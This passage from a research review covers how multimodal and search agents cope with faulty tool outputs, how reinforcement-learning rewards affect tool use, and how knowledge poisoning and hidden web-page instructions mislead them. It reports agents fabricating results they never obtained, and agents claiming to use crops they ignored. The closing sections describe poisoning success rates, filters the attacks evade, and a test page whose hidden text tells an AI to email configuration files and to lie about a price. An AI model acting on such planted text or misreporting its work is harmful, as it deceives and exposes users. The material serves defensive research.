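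The effect of a warning varies between studies. Kraishan added a line telling the Claude models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, but detection of quiet failures barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%. Zhu and colleagues used a more specific prompt, which told agents to look for missing fields, unreasonable values and wrong data types, and to stop and report the failure if they could find no way around it. This prompt may have worked better because it was more specific, because the errors were obvious, or both. It still left a large gap between silent and announced failures.

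An agent that accepts a bad tool result may go on to invent one. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that 6% to 26% of runs with a fault ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained. This happened when the agent accepted faulty data as soon as it received it, before retrying anything. The type of fault mattered more than the choice of model. Adding a second language model to check the tool outputs and flag what the agent should correct reduced the problem.

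### Whether training on failures helps

Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (*PALADIN*, 2025) trained agents to recover from failures instead of just warning them. They used GPT-5 to create more than 50,000 examples of tool use, about 80% of which included a failure and a sensible response to it, such as waiting and trying again, switching to another tool, or stopping to explain. When something goes wrong in use, the trained agent also looks up the most similar case in a bank of more than 55 failures and follows the recovery steps stored with it.

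The reported recovery rate rose from 23.75% for an untrained model to 89.86%, although the results table lists the higher figure, for Gemma-3-12B, as 89.68%. Without the lookup, the rate fell to 61.4%. A simpler system, in which a second model spotted errors and chose from a list of prepared fixes, reached 76.34%, so much of the benefit seems to come from having a suitable fix available.

But an agent can look up a fix only if it knows that something has failed. Most of the failures that Vuddanti and colleagues list are explicit, such as timeouts, refused permissions, missing pages and garbled data. Their lookup compares error signatures, and a wrong result like 1,801 has no signature because it looks like any other number. They mention that an injected error could be silent, but they describe their benchmark as testing recovery "after explicit failures" and give no separate score for silent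 ones. GPT-5 both simulated the tools and graded the agents.

The rise to 89.86% is therefore good evidence that training helps agents respond to announced failures, but little evidence about silent ones. Training on silent errors might still work. DianJin-OCR-R1, the system that compares several transcripts of an image, learned to handle OCR mistakes that came with no warning. However, it could check each transcript against the others and the image, and an agent with a single wrong number may have nothing similar to check it against.

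### A faulty calculator or the wrong numbers

Real calculators are rarely at fault. In a table of common tool errors, Sun and colleagues list only bad inputs for the calculator and mark faults in the tool itself "NA". They list both kinds of error for OCR, since the image may be blurred or the program may misread a clear one.

When the numbers come from an image, a wrong input is much more likely than a faulty calculator. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 258 tasks that required them to take information from images and use it in tool calls. Even the best model completed fewer than half. In 53% of failures among capable models, the model followed the right steps but read the wrong information in an image. Smaller models more often failed at deciding what to do. As planning improves, misreading therefore makes up a larger share of the remaining mistakes.

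*MathOPEval* (2025) reports a similar result for visual mathematics problems. In a manual check of 100 solutions, half of which had faulty reasoning, 86% of the errors were in reading the image and 2% were in the reasoning process. The sample is small and the models are old, but the difference is large.

The checks on 47 × 23 cannot catch a misread number. If the image shows 47 but the model reads 41, the calculator returns 943, the correct answer to 41 × 23. That result is positive, close to an estimate of 40 × 20 = 800, and ends in 3, as 41 × 23 should. Repeating the multiplication would give the same result, so only another look at the image could reveal the mistake.

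## When tool calls help, harm or go unused

An agent that is unsure of a digit in an image can call a tool to crop and enlarge that area. The crop may make the digit clear, miss it, or show only what the model could already see. Tools raise average accuracy in many tests, but an average doesn't show which calls helped. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of individual calls.

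### An answer before and after each call

Their agent used Qwen3-VL-30B, an open-weight vision-language model, and six tools: OCR, two object detectors, a cropping tool, a tool that outlines objects and one that estimates depth. It answered multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks. One was V\*, which asks about small objects in large photographs, and two were the 4K and 8K versions of HR-Bench, which uses very high-resolution images.

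The researchers asked the model for its best answer so far, as a single letter, just before each tool call and again as soon as the tool output was in its context. They used these extra questions only for measurement.

| Effect of the call on the model's answer | Share of 15,782 calls |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer became right | 11.8% |
| Right answer became wrong | 9.9% |
| No change | 78.3% |

In round numbers, 1,860 calls helped and 1,560 did harm, a net gain of about 300 right answers from almost 16,000 calls.

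Some of the 78.3% were still useful, since a detector might find the object that the next call enlarges, or a call might confirm an answer that was already right. The model also had to answer with one letter, without first reasoning about what it had just received, so it may have recovered later from some of the harmful calls. But the agent was clearly poor at choosing calls, since it proposed harmful ones almost as often as helpful ones.

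### When a tool contradicts the picture

Agents' over-trust in tools could explain some of the harm. Liu and colleagues had a vision-language model compare 1,000 sampled tool outputs with the images, and it judged that 802 could be checked. In 309 cases, the tool output was wrong but the agent had answered correctly before the call. After the call, the agent answered 43 of those 309 (13.9%) incorrectly.

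That figure is rough. The researchers ran the automatic judge twice, and for 35% of the tool calls the two runs gave different results on whether the output could be checked or whether it was correct. A wrong output may also concern something the question didn't ask about, which would make it easy to ignore.

In a controlled test that gave a clearer result, researchers used photographs with labelled objects and wrote the detector's report themselves. They reported either that the detector had found the object with high confidence or that it had found no such object. The object was present in every photograph. They measured the probability that the model would answer "yes" when asked whether the object was visible.

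| Prompt | After a true report | After a false report |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.993 | 0.142 |
| Sceptical | 0.991 | 0.461 |

The sceptical prompt told the model to distrust tool outputs that contradicted what it saw. This recovered a little over a third of the lost probability, but the model still leaned towards "no" on average. The prompt did almost no damage when the report was true. But "yes" was always the right answer, so the test can't show whether the same prompt would make a model reject a detector's correct report that an object is missing.

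In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) found that prompts of this kind can make models reject true statements as well as false ones. They tested ten open-weight reasoning models by placing a false statement about the image at the start of each model's reasoning. On natural-scene questions that the models could solve unaided, accuracy was 94% after a statement with no content, but the models recovered from a false one only 50% of the time. Training on examples of recovery worked better than prompting models to check the statement.

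The false statement in that experiment looked like the model's own thought, whereas tool outputs arrive in a separate message. This difference may matter, because moving the statement into the user's prompt made some models more likely to accept it and others less likely.

### The value of a call

A call is worth making if it improves the chance of a right final answer by enough to justify its cost. Liu and colleagues define its value as

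*V*(*h*, *a*) = *P*(right answer | *h*, run *a*) − *P*(right answer | *h*, skip *a*)

where *h* is everything that has happened in the task so far and *a* is the proposed call.

Suppose a model would read a sharply printed receipt correctly 97% of the time without an OCR call and 96% of the time with one. The call's value is −0.01, and it also takes time and tokens. If asked for today's exchange rate, the model might be right 5% of the time without a search and 90% with one, so the search's value is 0.85. A tool's value can also change during a task. Once the model has the rate, repeating the search adds little.

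Researchers cannot measure a tool call's value from logs of past tasks, because each log records what happened either with the call or without it. If an agent called the OCR tool and then gave the right total, the log doesn't record what it would have answered without the call. Comparing the agent's answers just before and after the call captures only the immediate effect, but the value depends on the final answer, after any further calls and reasoning. Researchers could estimate the value by restarting the agent many times from the same point, with and without the call, but they would have to do so for every call in every task.

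### What ToolGate learns instead

ToolGate is a small program that decides whether each tool call the model proposes should run. Liu and colleagues trained it on labels that only approximate a call's true value. They labelled a call as worth running only if the model's answer was wrong before it and right after it, and the final answer was also right. They labelled every other call as not worth running, including calls that only helped towards a later success. In one training set, only 5.5% of calls were labelled as worth running.

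ToolGate reads the question, the model's reasoning, the earlier calls with their outputs, and the proposed call, but not the image or the proposed call's output. A text encoder converts what ToolGate reads into 384 numbers. Nine more numbers record how far the task has gone, whether this is the first call, whether the model has already used this tool, and which of the six tools it wants to use. ToolGate multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is at least 0.5, the harness runs the call. Otherwise, the model receives a fixed message saying that the call was skipped.

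| Model | ToolGate's training data | Accuracy | Tokens used | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | No gate | 70.83% | 100% | 2.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Other datasets | 71.15% | 64% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Same benchmarks | 72.48% | 67% | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | No gate | 75.22% | 100% | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Other datasets | 75.30% | 69% | 0.20 |

ToolGate cut token use by about a third without lowering average accuracy. The gain of 1.65 percentage points in the third row is weaker evidence, because that version of ToolGate had probably learned from runs on the questions it was then tested on. Its training data included 191 runs from V\*, 800 from HR-Bench 8K and 1,919 from MME-RealWorld-Lite, which exactly match the number of test questions in each benchmark. For the larger model, training on the same benchmarks lowered accuracy by 1.32 points.

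ToolGate saved this much even though it was not very good at recognising useful calls. It scored a call with a positive label above one without only about two-thirds of the time. A version that was given only the type of tool the agent was trying to call reached 72.14% accuracy with 75% of the tokens. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning that certain tools rarely helped this agent.

The benchmarks may also explain some of the reduction in tool calls, because the larger model could answer most of the questions about as well without tools. With a stricter threshold of 0.7, it made only one call per 20 questions and still scored 74.37%, less than a point below its score with unlimited calls. The reduction might not carry over to faded receipts or dense documents, and Liu and colleagues warn that a strict gate could block evidence that such tasks need.

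A simpler approach would be to let the model judge each call for itself. When the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-30B to report whether a tool was worthwhile, it made 5.88 calls per question instead of 2.73, and its accuracy fell to 60.0%, from a baseline of 70.8%. Telling it to use tools sparingly reduced calls to 2.40 per question and accuracy to 69.8%. With the second instruction, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 70.2% on V\* but rose from 72.6% to 75.3% on HR-Bench 8K, so the model was cutting useful calls along with useless ones.

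### Calls whose results go unused

A model can also call a tool, receive a good result and ignore it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested DeepEyes, PixelReasoner and CodeV, three models that other researchers had trained to crop and enlarge images. On V\* questions, they replaced each model's first crop with either one that showed the relevant object or a random one that didn't, then read what the model wrote next.

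DeepEyes reported the object as present in 98.8% of the crops that lacked it, and PixelReasoner did so in 56.9%. CodeV made the opposite mistake, reporting the object as absent from 87.9% of the crops that showed it. In one example, the researchers replaced crops with a random image and a black one, and PixelReasoner and DeepEyes still reported the target as present. Both answered the question correctly, which was possible because the original photograph was also in their context.

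All three models called tools on more than 94% of questions, but having the tools raised their accuracy by at most 3.0 points and sometimes lowered it. A user who read the reasoning would believe that the answer came from the enlarged image.

This seems to contradict the earlier result, in which a false report overrode what the model could see. The reason may be that the false report was a sentence, while the ignored outputs were pictures. In *FaithEyes*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how much attention their own model gave to each part of its context while answering, and found that images received far less than text. This explanation is tentative because the experiments used different models. If it is right, OCR text and search results are more likely to mislead a model than a bad crop is.

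A before-and-after comparison can't detect an ignored crop, because an answer might improve just from the extra step. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, therefore compared three continuations from the same point in a task. In one the model answered at once, in another it received the crop it had asked for, and in the last it received random patches of the same image at the same size. If *U* is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, they calculated

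*D* = *U*<sub>crop</sub> − *U*<sub>now</sub> and *E* = *U*<sub>crop</sub> − *U*<sub>random</sub>

A call was needed if *D* was clearly above zero, and the model used its content if *E* was too. If the probability is 0.60 without the call, 0.90 with the real crop and 0.89 with random patches, then *D* is a large 0.30, but *E* is only 0.01 because random patches helped almost as much as the real crop.

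In the model that Peng and colleagues started from, only 10% to 12% of calls passed both tests. In agents that other groups had released, 47% to 84% of calls failed at least one test. The method works only for cropping, because search results and OCR transcripts have no obvious equivalent of a random patch.

### How training rewards useless calls

Wang and colleagues blame useless calls partly on a common rule in reinforcement learning, which gives a bonus whenever the answer is right and the model has called a tool. A model that can answer from the original photograph gets the bonus by adding any crop. They also note that the tool returns an image with no sign of whether it is useful, so nothing prompts the model to check.

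When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, the model's accuracy on V\* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, so it needed the crops less. Over the same period, the share of irrelevant crops that it described as showing the object rose from 51.7% to 100%.

FaithEyes, the system that Wang and colleagues built, changes both the reward and the feedback. After each call, the same model takes on a second role. It sees only the question and the new image, and judges whether the image shows what the question asks about. If it does, the image and the judgement go into the context. If not, the system discards the image and passes on only the judgement with its reason, so the main model can crop again or return to the original photograph. The tool reward is the share of calls that ran properly and produced a useful image:

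*r*<sub>tool</sub> = 1 − (*n*<sub>failed</sub> + *n*<sub>unhelpful</sub>) / *n*<sub>calls</sub>

If a model makes three tool calls, and one crashes and another crops the wrong area, it receives a third of the full tool reward. A single good call earns the full reward, so making more calls can't increase it.

The table shows the results of removing each change. The last two columns give the share of tasks with at least one useful image, counting only tasks in which the model produced a new image and answered correctly.

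| Version of FaithEyes | Average accuracy on V\* and HR-Bench | Useful image, V\* | Useful image, HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.4% | 86.7% | 53.1% |
| Without judgements in the context | 77.8% | 78.8% | 15.7% |
| Without the new reward | 78.1% | 75.5% | 9.8% |
| Without either | 76.1% | 72.2% | 4.6% |

On HR-Bench 8K, the complete version was over ten times as likely as the plainest one to have produced a useful image when it answered correctly. Average accuracy differed by only 3.3 points, so accuracy alone would hardly have revealed the problem. FaithEyes also used fewer tokens than CodeV, by 24.7% on V\* and 54.1% on HR-Bench 8K.

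These figures depend on the judgement of Qwen3-VL-235B, which wrote the explanations that FaithEyes learned from and later graded its images using a different prompt. An image counts as useful if it shows the right object, but a model can still ignore or misread it. For example, a crop centred on the price of 12.80 would count as useful even if the model then read 72.80.

In *ToolVision*, Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied when to reward a model for calling a tool. When they rewarded only right answers, the model stopped calling tools altogether, because each call was another chance for something to fail. When they added the same bonus for every successful tool use, the model learned pointless operations, such as rotating the image or displaying it again unchanged.

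Their solution was to measure in advance which questions tools helped with. Before reinforcement learning, the model tried each question 16 times without tools. If it was right at most eight times, it tried eight more times with tools available but optional. A question received a large bonus weight (*w* = 0.5) if at least two of those eight attempts succeeded with a tool and at most one succeeded without. It received a small weight (0.2) if exactly one succeeded with a tool. Questions that the model could usually answer unaided had a weight of zero. The full reward was

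*R* = *R*<sub>answer</sub> + 0.2*R*<sub>format</sub> + *wR*<sub>tool</sub> − 0.05 max(0, *n* − 6)

*R*<sub>answer</sub> is 1 if the answer is right, and *R*<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the response is properly formatted. *R*<sub>tool</sub> is 1 if the answer is right, the model called at least one tool, and no call failed. The last term is a small penalty for each call after the sixth.

This comes closer to measuring the value of a call, since it uses attempts both with and without tools. But the rule doesn't directly compare the two success rates. A model could answer a question correctly in eight of 16 attempts without tools and in only two of eight with tools available. The question would still receive the largest bonus if the model used a tool in both of those two successes.

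The weights still made a large difference. ToolVision scored 85.9% on V\*, against 77.0% for a version with the same bonus on every question and 77.5% for the original model. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, the three scored 85.1%, 81.7% and 81.9%. The trained model also matched tools to tasks, calling OCR on 84% of the OCRBench questions and a counting tool on every question in a counting test. Its counts were off by 11.56 objects on average, compared with 14.76 for the counting tool alone, so it did more than copy the tool's output.

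Part of the improvement came from an earlier stage of training, in which the model imitated worked examples. Small models often learn from a stronger model's tool calls, but the stronger model may crop by estimating coordinates that a small one can't judge. Mao and colleagues' model scored 59.7% on V\* after imitating such examples, well below its starting score. They replaced these with examples in which each step had to produce evidence that a group of eight models, some of them small, could use. That raised the score at this stage to 77.0%.

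FaithEyes and ToolVision disagree on whether a wrong answer should cancel the reward for using tools. When Wang and colleagues tried that rule, up to 18% of the model's tool calls failed to run, and it eventually stopped using tools. ToolVision uses the same rule without this collapse, perhaps because it gives this reward only on questions where the model has already succeeded with a tool.

Neither reward depends on whether the model used what the tool returned. Peng and colleagues' own system does account for this, by rewarding only calls that pass both of their tests. This reduced the share of calls that failed at least one test to between 31% and 36%, the lowest of any agent they compared. Zhao and colleagues left the reasoning unsupervised and mainly changed the training questions, keeping those that the current model answered better when given the right crop. Their model correctly recognised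 whether the object was in a crop 94.5% of the time, compared with 50.0% for DeepEyes.

### Accepting a result without checking it

The opposite behaviour, using a tool's result without checking it, is harder to count. *VisTRA* (Sugiyama, Koga and Nishijima, 2025) examined it in four OpenAI models answering 238 questions from V\*. The models could call an object detector, zoom in, or search an image section by section. GPT-4o labelled each step of the models' reasoning, including whether the model checked a detection before relying on it.

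In one question, the model had to say whether a green statue was to the left or right of a white one. The detector found only the white statue, so the model searched the picture section by section. The tool then labelled a bush as the green statue, and the model accepted this without zooming in. It answered "right", but the green statue was at the far left.

| Model | Accuracy when it accepted results directly | Accuracy when it checked them |
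|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.2% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o, further trained on 10 corrected examples | 78.6% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 80.7% | 89.9% |

All four models did better when they checked, but that doesn't prove that checking helped. The researchers counted a check only if it came after the model believed it had found every object, so the "direct" group includes questions on which the tools never found every object. Those questions were probably harder. The study also didn't record whether the tool outputs were correct, so it can't show how often a model accepted a wrong output.

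*VTC-Bench* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on harder problems. It has 680 questions and 32 image-processing tools, for tasks such as reading text in a damaged image or measuring an object. A typical question needs about five tools in sequence. The best of the 19 models, Gemini 3.0 Pro, solved 51.2% of the questions with tools and 44.4% without.

Zhu and colleagues traced each final answer back to the calls that contributed to it. GPT-5.2 made an average of 13.23 calls per problem through the benchmark's ready-made tools, and only 2.22 of them contributed. For Gemini 3.0 Pro the figures were 5.04 and 1.84. Some of the extra calls may have been reasonable experiments, since a model can't always predict which filter will make faded text readable. Tools did not help everywhere, and Gemini 3.0 Pro's score on counting problems fell from 42.4% without tools to 35.3% with the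 ready-made ones.

The researchers also describe a model that took a preliminary tool result as its final answer without checking it against the image, and so missed the correct object. They present this as one of two main types of failure but give only one example and no rate, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

### Whether stronger models do better

Stronger models seem to need fewer visual tools. Without ToolGate, Qwen3-VL-235B made about half as many calls as the 30B version, and its performance did not drop when ToolGate blocked most of them. More of the calls in tests like these will become unnecessary as models get better at reading images. On VTC-Bench, however, the leading commercial models gained more from tools than most open-weight models did. GPT-5.2 improved by 8.5 points when it could write its own image-processing code, while the instruction-following version of Qwen3-VL-235B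 lost 2.6 points. A strong model can benefit more from tools when it can't do a task from the image alone.

The evidence on unused results comes mainly from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters trained specifically to crop images. The cause researchers identify doesn't depend on model size, so any developer who rewards tool use on questions the model can answer without tools risks teaching it to make calls whose results it doesn't use. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the largest commercial models do this, because Peng and colleagues' test requires access to the probabilities a model gives to each answer and the ability to swap images in the middle of a task.

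The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models are less prone to over-trust. The gap between direct and checked answers was smaller for GPT-4.5-preview (9.2 points) than for GPT-4o (16.2), but GPT-4.5-preview also accepted results directly more often than any other model in the study. Liu and colleagues tried their false detector report only on Qwen3-VL-30B, so a stronger model might resist it better. But in Tao and Yin's tests, altered tool outputs misled Claude Sonnet 4.6, despite its being a stronger model, about small tables that it could easily have checked.

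Better eyesight could help the traveller's agent catch a misread price, but not a false exchange rate, because nothing in the photograph contradicts it.

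## WebWatcher and the risk of planted search results

A false exchange rate would reach the traveller's agent through its search tool, and almost anyone can publish a web page that the tool could find. Visual search agents answer questions about pictures by looking things up on the web, so they depend on outside pages at nearly every step. Geng, Xia and colleagues (2025) describe in *WebWatcher* how they built and trained one at the Chinese company Alibaba.

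### What WebWatcher reads

WebWatcher is a vision-language model with five tools and a limit of 15 tool calls per question. The table's last column shows who, besides the developer, could have written what the model reads.

| Tool | What the model sends | What the tool returns | Who could have written it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image search | An image's address | Ten images, with captions and page addresses | The pages' owners |
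| Text search | One or more queries | Ten results, with titles, excerpts and addresses | The pages' owners |
| Page visit | A page's address and a goal | A summary of the page for that goal | The page's authors, through a summarising program |
| Code | A Python program | The program's result | No outsider, unless the program uses figures from the web |
| OCR | An image's address | The text in the image | Whoever made the image |

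The tool descriptions tell the model to use image search only once. To visit a page, the model gives the tool a goal, and the tool returns a summary written for that goal instead of the page itself. In a newer agent, *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026), the model writes this summary itself. Either summary can leave out the page's date or author, which might have given the model reason to doubt the page.

### How it learned to search

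Geng and colleagues needed training questions that a single search could not answer. They followed links between pages on sites such as Wikipedia and GitHub, and had GPT-4o write questions from what they collected. The harder questions used vague descriptions in place of names and dates. The researchers then replaced the subject's name with a phrase such as "the object in the image" and attached a photograph from a Google search. This conversion and automatic checks reduced the initial 180,000 questions to 100,000 examples.

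GPT-4o then answered questions with the real tools, and the researchers kept 8,000 runs as worked examples, some on questions from other datasets. Each run had to end with the right answer, pass GPT-4o's check of every step and include at least three tool calls. The last rule favours long searches, but because it discards runs that needed only one or two calls, it may train the model to make some of the useless calls described earlier.

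In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to predict the next tool call in these runs. Geng and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL, in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model made several attempts at each of 2,000 further questions and learned to favour attempts that scored above the average for that question. The score was

*R* = 0.2*r*<sub>format</sub> + 0.8*r*<sub>answer</sub>

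where *r*<sub>format</sub> is 1 if every tool call has the right form and *r*<sub>answer</sub>, between 0 and 1, measures how well the answer matches the correct one. Nothing in this score depends on the quality of the pages. An attempt that relied on a bad page would score as well as one that relied on a good page if both reached the right answer.

Most of the model's improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. Without it, malformed tool calls kept the model's scores near zero for many steps of reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, the model began reinforcement learning at 0.45 out of 1 on LiveVQA, which asks about recent news pictures, and at 0.30 on BrowseComp-VL, the researchers' own benchmark of questions that require several pages. It started at 0.12 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written academic questions. Reinforcement learning then raised the LiveVQA score steadily,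 while the other two fluctuated.

In *OpenSearch-VL*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gained more from reinforcement learning. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 53.7% on three benchmarks before training, 64.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 71.8% after reinforcement learning. With a standard version of reinforcement learning, it reached only 67.6%. Their version could also learn from the early part of a run that later broke down, by ignoring everything from the start of three tool errors in a row. It counted only reported errors, such as timeouts and malformed requests, not silent ones.

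WebWatcher's training questions also use photographs that show the answer or something close to it, so identifying the picture can nearly finish the task. OpenSearch-VL instead uses photographs that show only where the search begins. Without this change, its average after supervised fine-tuning was 53.1% instead of 64.6%.

The table compares the larger versions on four benchmarks. MMSearch covers recent news and rare facts, and SimpleVQA asks factual questions about images.

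| System | BrowseComp-VL | LiveVQA | MMSearch | SimpleVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 5.5% | 29.7% | 18.7% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o, given search results once | 13.4% | 34.0% | 24.1% | 61.6% |
| WebWatcher-32B | 27.0% | 58.7% | 55.3% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with tools, no extra training | 35.1% | 45.5% | 53.9% | 58.7% |
| OpenSearch-VL-32B | 43.8% | 70.5% | 72.3% | 76.2% |

Some of OpenSearch-VL's lead comes from its newer base model, Qwen3-VL, which beat WebWatcher on BrowseComp-VL before any extra training. On Humanity's Last Exam, WebWatcher-32B scored 13.6%, below the reasoning models o4-mini (16.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (15.8%). The paper's text also gives a figure of 18.2%, which its results table contradicts. With 32 attempts per question, WebWatcher answered 41.9% of the questions correctly at least once, but a user would not know which attempt to believe.

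### From a photograph to a sourced answer

Chen and colleagues based one of their questions on a photograph of Australia Zoo. The question is when the wife of the man who took over the zoo's management in 1991 became an Australian citizen, and it doesn't name the zoo or either person. The answer is 20 November 2009. An agent with WebWatcher's tools might find this date in four calls.

1. Image search returns similar pictures, with captions that name Australia Zoo. The owners of the pages wrote the captions.
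2. Text search for the zoo's manager in 1991 returns titles and excerpts that name Steve Irwin. Page owners wrote these too.
3. A visit to a page about Steve Irwin, with the goal of finding his wife's name, returns a summary that names Terri Irwin. The page's authors supplied the facts, and on a wiki they could be anyone. The summariser chose which facts to pass on.
4. A visit to a page about Terri Irwin returns the date, again in a summary of other people's text. The agent gives the date and cites the page.

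Outsiders wrote the material behind all four tool outputs, and each output affects the next request. If the captions named a different zoo, the later searches would all be about that zoo. The agent could then give a date from an accurate page about the wrong person, and a user who checked the citation would see that it supported the date.

### Mistakes that need no attacker

Search results can mislead an agent even when they were written in good faith. Image search finds pictures that look alike, so it might rank a different zoo with a similar entrance first. A profile of Terri Irwin from early 2009 could not mention her Australian citizenship because she did not have it yet. If a page gave both the date she applied and the date she became a citizen, a summary might keep only the earlier one.

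Geng and colleagues published a run in which several things went wrong. The question showed a KenKen puzzle, a number grid in which marked groups of squares must reach given sums or products, and asked for the top row of the solution. Image search returned general lessons on KenKen, not this puzzle. Text search returned a result titled "4x4 KenKen puzzle", although its address pointed to a company's article about documentation. The model wrote that the article was not really about solving KenKen, but visited it anyway with the goal of finding a solution. The summary of the page described a practical method for 4×4 KenKen puzzles. If the address reflects the page's content, the summariser made up the method to suit the goal.

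The model later ran a program to check its grid against seven of the puzzle's groups. The output listed one check as failed and six as passed, but the model concluded that the whole grid was right. All seven checks fail when worked by hand, so the six passes were also wrong. Geng and colleagues still marked the answer, 4312, as correct because it matched the expected top row, so scoring only the final answer hides these mistakes.

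Comparing a model's scores with and without search results supplied before it answers gives a rough measure of the harm from ordinary results. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on SimpleVQA fell from 30.7% to 21.0% when it was given results, although larger versions of the model improved. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 fell from 61.6% to 55.9% on the same benchmark but improved on six others. These net changes don't distinguish the effects of near-matches from those of outdated pages or poor summaries.

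### Getting retrieved and being believed

An attacker can add false material to a collection that a model searches, which researchers call knowledge poisoning. To change an answer, the system must retrieve the planted item and the model must then believe it:

*P*(success) = *P*(retrieved) × *P*(believed | retrieved)

In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured these two probabilities separately. Their attacker publishes one altered image for each question and has no control over captions or other text and no access to the system. They tested 1,260 questions with collections of up to 30,000 everyday photographs plus the altered image. The system retrieved one image and passed it, without any text, to one of six models.

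In the largest collections, the system retrieved the false image for 57.2% to 88.0% of questions, depending on the set-up. When models received it, they gave the attacker's answer 69.8% of the time on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 69.5% of the time. Multiplying Claude's rate by the lowest retrieval rate, 57.2%, gives a predicted success rate of 39.8% for the whole attack, close to the measured 40.7%. Across all models and set-ups, the attack succeeded 40.16% to 65.40% of the time. These rates exclude the roughly 27% of attempts in which the altered image failed the researchers' own check, though a real attacker could try again.

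Even when a model could answer a question correctly with no image, the false image led it to the attacker's answer 62.4% of the time. Ignoring retrieved images would be a poor remedy, because genuine ones raised average accuracy from 49.3% to 83.6%. The models accepted a false colour 86.9% of the time, compared with 58.0% for a false count.

Earlier attacks planted text along with images. In *MM-PoisonRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) attacked very small collections. They succeeded up to 46.4% of the time without access to the system, and up to 56.8% with access to its retriever, the program that selects items from the collection. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) reports success rates of up to 98% in a much larger collection of 481,782 image-text pairs, after planting five pairs for each question. In *PoisonedEye*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) needed only one planted item.

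Simply adding a false item is usually not enough. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, the system rarely retrieved simpler planted items. *FAIRP* (2026), a newer attack that plants only images, found that unmodified images and images with random changes could not compete in retrieval. FAIRP can also target questions that a picture doesn't normally answer, such as who owns a building. Vis-Poison cannot attack those directly because it works by changing what the image shows.

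### Planted falsehoods and planted instructions

Planted search results can contain false claims or instructions to the model, such as to disregard the user's question. Respecting the trust boundary protects an agent from the instructions but not from the false claims.

Filters also catch some of these attacks more often than others. Liang and colleagues tested a text filter that looked for attempts to override a model's rules and then checked factual claims on the web. It blocked every PoisonedEye item in their sample, because that attack relies on a written instruction. It often blocked MM-PoisonRAG items, which state their false claims in words. But it blocked only 22.78% of the Vis-Poison images, because it relied on machine-written captions that usually left out the altered detail. A forged-image detector blocked just 3.89% of the Vis-Poison images.

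Extra evidence helps if it bears on the disputed fact. Ha and colleagues found that a second, genuine source helped the model recover the right answer. But when Liang and colleagues gave models three retrieved images instead of one, the share of responses that gave the attacker's answer fell only from 70.6% to 63.1%. The extra images came from a general photograph collection, so most of them probably showed something else and could not contradict the false one.

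Other defences have had modest results. *Poisoned-MRAG* tested four, including paraphrasing and removing duplicates, and found that they gave limited protection and had drawbacks. *SafeSearch* (2025) ran 300 tests of search agents on unreliable results, covering five types of risk, including misinformation and indirect prompt injection. Adding reminders to the agents' prompts gave only limited protection.

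### Whether the results apply to the open web

The web is far larger than any of these collections, and a larger collection makes the attack harder. In one Vis-Poison set-up, the system retrieved the false image for 81.1% of questions from a collection of 1,000 photographs, but for only 57.2% from a collection of 30,000. The false image also had little competition, since a general collection probably contains few pictures of the blue-chinned sapphire, a bird in one of the paper's examples. A web search could return many genuine ones. Search engines also rank pages by more than their similarity to the query, so a new page on an unknown site may never reach the first ten results.

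WebWatcher reads ten results at a time and can search repeatedly, so a planted page doesn't have to rank first and may have several chances to appear. The agent will also see more genuine pages, but this helps only if it compares the pages it reads.

*The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested six leading models on a simulated internet with unlimited access to truthful articles. Their accuracy collapsed when one plausible false article was placed at the top of the search results. The models did little extra searching, and their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Because the experiment placed the false article at the top by design, it doesn't measure how hard it would be for an attacker to get one there.

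*SimpleSearch-VL* adds a step in which the agent verifies its evidence before answering. The training reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for the correct format, and nothing separate for verification. The agent therefore learns to check sources only as far as checking improves its answers during training. If false pages are rare in training, the agent gets little training in looking for them.

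An attacker would probably have the best chance with obscure subjects, because fewer genuine pages compete for the top results. A false claim about a little-known bird might compete with only a few pages, while a false euro–dollar rate would have to outrank banks and news sites. Models are also easier to mislead when they have little information about a subject. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the models gave the attacker's answer to 76.4% of the hard questions and 63.3% of the easy ones.

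## Text that the model reads and the user does not see

Software often prepares a page, image or document for the model separately from the version it shows the user, and the two can contain different words. If the text that misled the model is only in the model's version, a user who doubts the agent's answer won't find that text by opening the cited page.

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, built a fake council web page about bin collections to see what an AI assistant would receive. The page contained six instructions for AI readers, five invisible to an ordinary visitor and one in a visible note. They asked the assistant to write a file, run a command, create a task, email configuration files to an outside address, start another agent and tell the user that the service was free. Text extractors keep the words in a page's code but don't apply the styling that hides some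 of them, so four of the six instructions, including the visible note, reached the model as ordinary text. Visitors saw a subscription price of £52, but the model also received a request, a few lines after the price, to say there was no charge.

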